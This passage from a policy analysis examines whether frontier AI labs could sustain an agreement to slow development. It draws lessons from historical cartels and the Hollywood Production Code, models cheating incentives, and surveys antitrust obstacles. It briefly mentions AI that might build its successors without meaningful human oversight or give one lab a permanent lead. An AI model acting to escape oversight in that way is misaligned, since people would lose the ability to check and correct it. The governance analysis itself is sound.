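| Growing competition from outsiders | 7 | 6.4 years |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 years |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 years |

Cheating ended only six of the 81, though it is what economists usually worry about most. Many of the others put up with some cheating for years. The 2006 survey also looked closely at 50 cartels in 19 industries. New competitors ended just over a third of these, failed bargaining about a quarter, and cheating less than a tenth. War and legal action ended about another quarter. In broader samples, cheating and disagreement together account for 24% to 59% of breakdowns, so the ranking of causes depends partly on how researchers classify a quarrel.

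Outsiders probably did more damage than the table shows, because members sometimes confessed to cartels that outsiders had already ruined. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, under indictment over vitamins, told the authorities about its cartel in methionine, a feed additive. That cartel no longer had much effect on prices because Monsanto, a large and growing producer, had refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc didn't mention its cartel in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market.

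A third of the 81 cartels had agreed in advance what to do when sales didn't match the plan. In the vitamin A cartel, a company that finished the year well over its quota had to buy vitamins from those that had sold too little. At any given time, cartels with such a scheme were about a seventh as likely as others to collapse without the authorities' intervention. Cartels that punished members were about four times as likely to collapse. Punishment may not have caused these collapses, since Levenstein and Suslow think members who punished each other often had deeper disagreements about how to share the market.

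Labs could use the vitamin producers' scheme to correct honest mistakes. If a training run went over an agreed limit, the lab would train correspondingly less the next quarter. This wouldn't help with a secret run that had already given a lab a decisive lead.

#### What doesn't carry over to the labs

Safety agreements would probably not last as long as cartels, which raise their members' profits from the start. A safety agreement mainly slows its members down and reduces their revenue. In return, they get a lower risk of disaster, but that benefit is hard to observe and outsiders share it. A lab that doubts the danger would lose little if the agreement collapsed.

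Two differences favour the labs. Prosecutors ended most of the cartels in the 2010 study, but a government might welcome a safety agreement. The labs may also need less time. A pacing agreement that lasted seven years, the median for those cartels, would run until the end of 2033, and Anthropic's Jack Clark thought an AI would probably have trained its own successor by the end of 2028.

### The Hollywood Production Code

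Hollywood studios had an agreement more like a safety pledge, because it restricted what they could sell. They formed a trade association under Will Hays in 1922, largely to keep the government from censoring films. *Investigation of concentration of economic power* (1940), a US government study, describes how the studios gradually disregarded their early pledges.

In 1930 the Hollywood studios adopted a code that promised no film would lower its viewers' morals. Then the Depression cut weekly cinema attendance from about 80 million to 55 million in three years, and the studios tried to win audiences back with films about sex and gangsters. In *Show Stoppers*, the historian Koppes compares their problem to that of any cartel, since each studio gained by undercutting the common standard. A studio that objected to a ruling could appeal to a "jury" of executives from the other studios, who usually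 took its side because they knew they might need the same favour later.

The Catholic Church made this leniency expensive. It organised a Legion of Decency in 1933, and the cardinal in Philadelphia ordered a boycott that cut takings at neighbourhood cinemas by 15–20%. In 1934 the association created the Production Code Administration, run by Joseph Breen, a Catholic layman. His office checked scripts before filming and then the finished films, and gave its seal to films that passed. A studio that released a film without the seal faced a $25,000 fine. Appeals now went to the association's board in New York, where they rarely succeeded.

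The seal mattered more than the fine because the studios controlled the best cinemas. Quimbee's *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc* records that the five largest studios owned only 17% of American cinemas in the 1940s. But in cities of more than 100,000 people, they had ties to 70% of the first-run cinemas, which showed new films first. A producer who had never agreed to the code still had to follow it to get a film into those cinemas.

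Howard Hughes discovered this in 1946, when the association moved to withdraw the seal from his film *The Outlaw* because of its advertising. He asked a federal court to stop the withdrawal and lost (Bright, 1946, *Hughes Tool Co. v. Motion Picture Ass'n of America, Inc*). The Motion Picture Herald (1946) explained that his contract with the distributor United Artists required a seal, so "if the seal goes off the picture must go out".

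#### How the seal lost its power

In 1948 the Supreme Court upheld findings that the film studios had conspired to fix prices and monopolize the market. The ABA Journal's *May 3, 1948* explains that the Court left the question of the cinemas to a lower court, which ruled that the five studios that owned them must give them up. The Department of Justice's *The Paramount Decrees* describes the resulting separation of film distribution from cinemas.

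Cinema owners also had more films to choose from. Koppes reports that foreign films rose from 19% of the major companies' features in 1946 to 43% in 1956. Television helped to halve attendance by the mid-1950s, which made owners more willing to show any film that would draw a crowd. The threat of government censorship behind the code weakened in 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled that the constitution's guarantee of free speech covered films.

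In 1953 Breen refused a seal to *The Moon Is Blue*, a mild comedy in which a young woman talks frankly about seduction and virginity. United Artists had required a seal in its contract with Hughes seven years earlier, but it deleted that requirement from its contract with the film's director, Otto Preminger. Three national cinema chains were willing to show the film. It cost about $400,000 to make and brought in $3.5 million in the United States and Canada, so a $25,000 fine would have taken less than 1% of its earnings. The code formally remained in force until 1968, but producers now knew they could make money without a seal.

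Control of the cinemas didn't make the code work until the studios used it against offenders. They already had that control in the early 1930s, when the code was failing. Once they began excluding offenders, this worked for as long as producers had no other way to reach a large audience. Too much changed after 1948 to say how much of the code's decline was due to the court's ruling alone.

Computing power is the labs' nearest equivalent to first-run cinemas. Three members of the Frontier Model Forum, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, rent it out, and they could in principle refuse any developer that rejected common safety rules. That would put pressure even on labs that had promised nothing, as the seal did on independent producers. But a developer can also buy its own chips, mostly from Nvidia, which isn't a member of the Forum. Customers can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can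 download and run, much as cinemas could turn to foreign films.

### The last round

An agreement can also end without any outsider if its members know which round will be the last. Suppose two labs know that their race will finish in eight quarters. Nobody can punish a breach in the eighth quarter, so both labs will breach then. In the seventh, each lab expects the other to breach in the eighth whatever happens, so neither gains by complying and both breach. The same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter, so the agreement fails in the first.

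For AI labs, the last round would be the moment when one lab's lead became permanent. The leader might have AI that improves itself faster than any rival can match, and would then have no reason to fear a boycott or a renewed race. A lab that expected to reach that position by breaking the agreement could ignore any threat of later punishment. A deposit could still deter it, provided the winner couldn't take the money back.

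War created a last round in an agreement between Dow Chemical and German bromine producers that reserved certain regions for the Germans. Levenstein and Suslow report that Dow began selling in those regions as soon as it became clear that the war had stopped the Germans from exporting, and so from punishing Dow.

#### When nobody knows the date

Uncertainty about the end helps, because a lab that cheats today may have to live with the consequences for years. Take the earlier payoffs of 3 per quarter for mutual compliance, 1 for mutual racing and 5 for cheating a compliant rival, with an ordinary investor's discount factor of 0.97. Compliance pays as long as the chance of the race being decided in any quarter stays below these limits:

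| Time to discover and answer a breach | Highest tolerable chance per quarter |
|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 48% |
| 2 quarters | 27% |
| 4 quarters | 13% |
| 6 quarters | 8% |

With fast detection, then, labs could keep an agreement even if they thought the race would probably be over within a year.

These limits assume the chance stays constant. If the chance is rising, and both labs can foresee the quarter in which it will pass the limit, they know the agreement will fail then. That quarter becomes a known last round, and cooperation unravels backwards from it, even though nobody knows when the race itself will end.

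A strict enough agreement could prevent this. If the members limit the use of AI to automate AI research, they also reduce the chance that any of them gains a permanent lead, which makes a last round less likely. It would also help if labs avoided a fixed expiry date and renewed the agreement some time before it ran out.

#### What the evidence from 2026 suggests

The chance of a decisive lead is probably rising. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is further evidence.

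But faster research makes a lead permanent only if being ahead makes a lab pull further ahead. If AI speeds up every lab equally, the leader and the labs behind it all reach each milestone sooner. METR's estimate covers one company, so it can't show whether the leader is accelerating faster than its rivals. Embedded evaluators could make comparable measurements at two or three labs, which would be much more informative.

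Labs therefore have a reason to agree early. While they are a few months apart and none expects to win soon, each faces a long future in which the others could retaliate if it broke the agreement. A lab about to automate its own research has much less to fear from retaliation.

### Outsiders in late 2026

An outsider here is a developer that competes with the members but has promised nothing. Some outsiders are already at the frontier. SpaceXAI belongs to neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the Paris Call, though it signed the White House Accord.

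American labs worry most about Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models. Those models are some months behind the best American models overall, and the true gap is probably larger because the leading labs have stronger models that they haven't released. Axios reported that US labs and policymakers fear a one-sided slowdown would give China the lead. Open-weight models are also particularly hard to bring into an agreement, because a developer that joined later couldn't take back the copies people had already downloaded.

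New American labs can become major competitors within a few years, though most are small and easy to overlook. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. A pacing agreement might itself produce new competitors if ambitious researchers left the member labs to work somewhere without a limit. These competitors would need billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which gives the members some protection, but investors have supplied such sums before.

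#### Cartels that lost to outsiders

Outsiders can grow quickly, as they did in the vitamin industry. Chinese producers' share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and by the first half of 1994 the cartel's members had recognised that their agreement was no longer viable.

Igami and Sugaya (2022), in *Measuring the Incentive to Collude*, estimated whether members of several vitamin cartels still gained by keeping their agreements. Members of the vitamin C cartel probably no longer did when it collapsed in 1995, while members of the vitamin A and E cartels clearly did until the authorities stepped in in 1999. According to *Collusion Course*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Chinese producers' cheaper manufacturing method and a fall in demand had both hurt the vitamin C cartel, which might have survived either one alone. An agreement can therefore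 survive some competition from outsiders, as long as its members still gain enough from keeping it.

#### How large a lead the members need

A rough calculation shows how this might work for labs. Suppose the members start six months ahead of the best outsider. Each member's payoff from complying starts at 3 per quarter and falls steadily to 0 as the outsider catches up. In the original game, 0 was the payoff to a lab that held back while its rival raced. The payoffs from cheating and racing stay at 5 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

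| Time to discover and answer a breach | Smallest lead at which compliance pays | Time to reach it at half the outsider's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 2.8 months | 6.4 months |
| 2 quarters | 3.5 months | 5.0 months |
| 4 quarters | 4.8 months | 2.5 months |
| 6 quarters | 5.7 months | 0.5 months |

Compliance stops being worthwhile for the members well before the outsider catches up. If the outsider is two quarters behind, members reach that point after losing about two and a half months of their lead. This takes five months if they develop at half the outsider's speed, and two and a half months if they pause completely.

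The real limit may be tighter, because the calculation assumes that the members' lead over the outsider stops shrinking once it reaches the minimum. If members expect it to keep shrinking, they can foresee a last round and may start cheating at once. They could avoid this by agreeing at the start to match the outsider's speed once their lead falls to, say, four months. The agreement would then provide only a short delay and some protection against the members racing each other.

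Fear of a disaster wouldn't help much at that stage, because members can't make themselves safer by holding back while an outsider that has caught up keeps racing.

Members could tolerate a smaller lead if they caught breaches faster. They would also have more time if the outsider depended on their models. Some developers improve their models by training them on the answers of better ones, and such a developer would probably slow down if the better models came out more slowly. Members could slow it further by protecting their models from copying, but this wouldn't slow an outsider that could reach the frontier through its own research.

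The most complete solution is to include the outsiders in the agreement. According to ABC News, Amodei thinks the US and its adversaries could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices "relatively little strategic advantage". That is plausible if the other side also slows down, but if it doesn't, even a modest slowdown will eventually use up a six-month lead.

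### Pressure from investors

A lab may also leave an agreement because it is too short of money to wait. In the study of 81 cartels, Levenstein and Suslow found that a cartel was about 3.4 times as likely to collapse without the authorities' intervention when one of its members earned too little to cover its interest payments. General interest rates made no detectable difference. A company that may soon fail has little to fear from later punishment, and stronger members may prefer to drive it out of business rather than keep cooperating with it.

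Labs face a corresponding danger when a member has to raise money soon and needs an impressive new model to do it. Google and Meta can pay for AI from their advertising profits, so they can wait longer than a lab that depends on its next funding round. An agreement could time its limits so that no member had to approach investors in the middle of a long pause.

In September, ABC News reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for public offerings that could break records, though OpenAI said it would hold off this year while it continued its safety work. Anthropic went ahead with its offering in November. The cash from an offering that large makes a lab much less likely to run short, so it can be more patient. But the new shareholders can sell whenever growth disappoints them, and employees who hold shares will notice the price, both of which push the lab to be less patient.

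Besides the labs' own shareholders, a long slowdown could hurt chipmakers, data-centre owners and ordinary savers, who would all have reason to want it over. Axios put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%.

Anthropic still announced a training delay in the same month as its offering. That is mildly encouraging, but six weeks is too short to test shareholders' patience. Because the company's shares now trade publicly, researchers can measure how the price moves when it announces or extends a delay. If the price falls much less when rivals also delay, shareholder pressure would give labs a reason to slow down together.

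## What antitrust law allows

Labs that slow down together may worry their shareholders less, but they may also be violating antitrust law, which most other countries call competition law. Courts and regulators are suspicious of agreements between competitors, and most ways for labs to hold each other to a promise involve such agreements. A joint cap on training or releases limits output. Labs that exchange information about unreleased models could use it to coordinate their commercial plans. If several labs refuse to deal with one that broke its word, they are boycotting it. Only reputation largely avoids the problem, because customers and recruits decide separately whether to avoid a lab.

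### Automatic illegality and the rule of reason

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans every agreement "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover many ordinary contracts, so American courts mostly use one of two tests.

Some agreements between competitors are automatically illegal, or illegal per se. Once a plaintiff proves that the competitors made the agreement, the court won't consider their reasons for it. Price fixing is the standard example, and courts usually treat agreements to limit output the same way. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm.

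Public safety may not count as such a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts that the Court called this defence a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. Labs could still argue that a safety measure makes their products better for customers. That argument works for a rule that stops agents from deleting customers' files, but less well for one that protects strangers from a catastrophe.

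### The dressmakers' tribunal

The Supreme Court ruled most harshly against private punishment in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). American dress designers had little legal protection against copying, so a guild of dress and textile manufacturers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them because the Guild had threatened to cut off their supplies.

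The Guild sent shoppers to look for copies in the stores. It held trials and appeals to decide whether a dress was a copy, audited its members' books and fined members who sold to blacklisted shops. Blacklisting was a serious threat to a fashionable shop, since the members made more than 60% of the dresses in the higher price range.

The Court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's order to stop the boycott. It agreed that the Commission didn't have to consider whether the boycott was a reasonable response to copying. Even if copying was wrong, the manufacturers had no right to organise what the Court called an "extra-governmental agency" to punish it.

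A pacing agreement would have nearly every feature of the Guild if it put evaluators inside the labs, set up a panel to hear complaints, required deposits and had members boycott any lab in breach. Its purpose would be far more important than protecting dress designs, but the Court ruled against the Guild without weighing the Guild's purpose.

### When a group may expel a member

The Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* in 1985. About 100 office supply shops owned a cooperative that bought goods in bulk. Non-members could buy from it at the same prices, but only members shared in its profits. The cooperative expelled Pacific without explaining why or giving it a hearing, and Pacific sued.

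The Court held that the expulsion wasn't automatically illegal, because a cooperative needs rules and a way to enforce them. Treating it as automatically illegal would make sense only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete. Otherwise, a court should apply the rule of reason.

This creates a dilemma for the labs, because expelling a member is legally safest when it is least effective as a penalty. An expelled lab that loses only a few useful warnings can still compete. If it loses access to computing power, it may not be able to, and it would have a much stronger antitrust case.

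The dilemma has exceptions, because a benefit can be valuable without being essential. In the earlier example, losing about $123 million a quarter would deter a lab from a breach worth $1 billion. A lab that had just raised $81 billion could lose that much and still compete almost as well as before. So expulsion could legally deter some breaches, but probably not a secret training run that might win the race.

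The Frontier Model Forum has a further problem because its members include nearly all the leading American labs. A court might find that they collectively have market power, even if membership itself is worth little.

The reason for an expulsion also matters. The diamond dealers' club mostly punished members who didn't pay their debts, which hardly restricts competition. A group of labs could defend expelling a member that leaked confidential warnings, because the group couldn't share warnings without a rule against leaks. Expelling a lab for training too large a model would be harder to defend, because it would punish the lab for competing too hard.

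Giving an accused lab a fair hearing wouldn't make an illegal boycott legal. The Supreme Court ruled against the Fashion Originators' Guild in 1941 even though the Guild had an appeals process. In 1985, it held that the lack of a hearing didn't make Pacific Stationery's expulsion from a purchasing cooperative an antitrust violation. Labs would still want fair hearings, since members have to trust the verdicts.

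### From a pledge to a pause

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, compares several kinds of cooperation between labs. A bare pledge carries the least antitrust risk, because a lab that decides on its own to pause has made no agreement with anyone. Competitors may also respond to each other's public conduct, as long as they don't agree to do so. This may be one reason Amodei described Anthropic's steps in November as "voluntary and unilateral".

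Conditional promises are much riskier. If Anthropic offered to extend its training delay provided that OpenAI and Google also delayed, it would be proposing terms to its competitors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it settled such a case against Valassis, which printed advertising inserts. Valassis had used a call with investors to describe how it would end a price war with its main rival. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down if others verifiably did the same. That statement was similar in form but too vague for a rival to accept. Reciprocal promises therefore carry the most legal risk, even though they are the most likely to hold without an outside enforcer.

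#### Standards and joint testing

Courts would probably judge a shared safety standard under the rule of reason, particularly if it only described how to test a model. A standard that barred members from releasing certain models would look more like a limit on output.

Joint evaluation also carries fairly little antitrust risk. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators. Access to unreleased models could reveal a rival's release dates, which competitors shouldn't share. An outside evaluator could reduce this risk by testing both labs' models and telling each only whether the other had passed.

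The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a federal law, already gives joint research some protection. Under it, courts must judge contracts to carry out qualifying research by the rule of reason. Labs that notify the government can also limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of the three times that amount that successful antitrust plaintiffs normally receive. But the law doesn't protect agreements that restrict the distribution of products, so it probably wouldn't cover a coordinated pause.

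#### Pausing together

Felstead analyses a scheme for coordinated pausing that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other labs stop work on similar models when they learn of the failure. They resume once they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

The legal risk depends on why the other labs pause. If each decides for itself under public pressure, the risk is small. If they have signed a contract with each other, a court could treat it as an agreement to limit output and find it automatically illegal. A third option is for each lab to sign only with a common auditor, which tells them all when to pause. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and its tests leave little room for discretion. But one lab's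 failed test would still stop its rivals from working, so a judge might not accept that separate contracts make a difference.

The features that make a pause enforceable also make it easier to prove in court that the labs have an agreement. Felstead points out that commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties are all evidence of one. Deposits are a particular problem because the bank holding them relies on courts, and a lab that had lost $10 billion could argue that the agreement was illegal and the penalty therefore void.

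The table gives a rough ranking under American law:

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pause required by law | Very low | The labs are obeying the law |
| Bare pledge | Low | There is no agreement |
| Joint evaluation | Fairly low | It resembles ordinary joint research |
| Shared safety standard | Moderate | It may keep products or competitors out |
| Expulsion from a group with minor benefits | Moderate | The members may have market power together |
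| Pause triggered by a common auditor | High | One lab's failure limits its rivals' output |
| Contract between labs to pause | Very high | A court may call it an output restriction |
| Joint refusal to supply computing power | Very high | It is a boycott over something essential |

### A professional body for AI engineers

*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests a way to make a stronger rule more defensible. The Supreme Court has sometimes been more lenient toward rules that professions such as medicine and law set for their own members. To be judged under the rule of reason, such a rule would have to come from a professional body, avoid directly affecting prices or output, and correct a market failure, usually that clients can't judge a professional's work for themselves.

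An association of AI engineers could forbid its members from building unsafe AI, much as a medical association forbids certain treatments. The paper argues only that such a ban could plausibly qualify for review under the rule of reason, and doesn't claim that the ban would survive that review.

A professional association would need some power over engineers. A doctor who loses a licence can't practise, but an AI engineer doesn't need one. The association could still make it easier for employees to refuse dangerous work, because they could point to a recognised professional standard. A rule against building models without adequate safeguards also has a better chance of surviving an antitrust challenge than a numerical cap on training, because a cap would affect output much more directly.

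### European law

The European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, but any agreement can in principle qualify for an exemption. To do so, it must bring economic or technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave some competition in place.

Two European cases suggest how this might apply to labs. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission allowed washing machine manufacturers to agree to stop making their least efficient models, partly because this would benefit the environment. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel emissions better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel. A standard that keeps unsafe AI models off the market looks more like the washing machine agreement, while an agreement to limit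 the pace of research worryingly resembles the carmakers' one. American labs that sell in Europe would have to satisfy both American and European antitrust law.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

The labs' endorsements of pacing prompted a lawsuit on 18 September 2026, when four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay. They also argue that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable.

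The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. American law generally lets competitors lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition.

The plaintiffs will have difficulty proving that there was an agreement. As reported, none of the three replies set a speed or a date, and companies that publicly support the same idea haven't necessarily agreed to act on it. They would also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed them. OpenAI had already paused some training in August, but for its own reasons. News reports showed no ruling in the case by early December.

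The suit is still a warning to the labs, because the next plaintiffs will have a much stronger case if the labs add the missing speed, date and penalties.

Legal risk also makes an agreement harder to sustain. Suppose that in the original two-lab game, the agreement costs each lab 1 per quarter in legal fees and possible damages for as long as it lasts. A lab that cheats secretly pays this too, because making the agreement is itself the offence. With a discount factor of 0.9, the longest the labs can take to respond to a breach and still deter cheating falls from 6.6 quarters to 3.8. If the cost is 2 per quarter, complying is worth no more than racing, so the agreement can't deter cheating at all.

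### Whether the labs need a waiver

Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He thought the government could mediate talks between labs. If it didn't want to take part, it would at least need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption to begin.

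They may both be right, because they were talking about different steps. OpenAI can let evaluators in without asking anyone's permission, but it can't negotiate with Anthropic on a limit to how fast they develop AI without legal risk. An antitrust waiver that covered only such talks wouldn't fully solve that problem, since the labs would still need permission to carry out whatever they agreed.

A waiver's protection also depends on who grants it. If the Department of Justice and the FTC promised not to sue, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs still could. An act of Congress could have stopped the subscribers' suit, which such a promise would not have done.

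Congress seems unlikely to exempt AI companies from antitrust law soon. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for them in the annual defence bill. But Huamani reported that Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption.

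*AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey published on 17 November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. Most respondents rejected a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One objected to agencies weighing safety against competition at all, partly because of the 1978 engineers' case, and worried that Congress might write rules that new technology would soon make obsolete. The Chamber published no count of the answers, so the survey shows the range of expert opinion better than its balance.

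In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and by July 2026 they were working on an update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The old guidelines protected some joint research if at least three independent efforts could compete with it. That protection would be little help to an agreement that included nearly every frontier lab.

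Labs could meanwhile ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states how the department would probably respond to a specific plan. They could start with a small plan, such as a common 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research. A favourable letter wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, but it would give the labs much more information than they have now. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing procedures allow more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

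### Whether an exemption would protect the leading labs

Critics suspect that the labs want an antitrust exemption for commercial reasons. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for an exemption broader than the narrow waiver Amodei described in public. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that his company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

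The critics have a point, because labs can profit from a slowdown even if AI is safe. Suppose three labs each have a third of the market and spend $20 billion a year on training. If they all halve their spending, each keeps its share and saves $10 billion a year, while customers get worse models. A court that sees only the spending cuts can't tell whether the labs are trying to prevent a disaster or save money.

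Safety standards can also keep competitors out. A $50 million test is a minor expense for Google but could bankrupt a start-up, so a standard written by the largest labs deserves particular suspicion.

This objection applies less to a voluntary pause, because outsiders could keep working and catch up, which makes a pause a poor way for the leading labs to protect their position. The danger to competition is greatest if the members also control something the outsiders need, or persuade the government to bind everyone to rules that suit the members.

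Congress could limit the danger by drafting an exemption narrowly. Felstead suggests amending the joint research law to allow pauses that respond to specific safety triggers, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. A 2025 draft from the Law Reform Institute, which he also discusses, would exempt only information and assistance that labs exchange to reduce the risks of frontier models. The agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The draft would protect warnings and probably joint testing, but it doesn't clearly cover a pause.

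An antitrust exemption for pausing could require an independent evaluator to confirm the danger before the labs stopped. It could also ban any discussion of prices or customers and make the labs publish the whole agreement. These conditions would make the exemption much less useful to labs that only wanted to save money.
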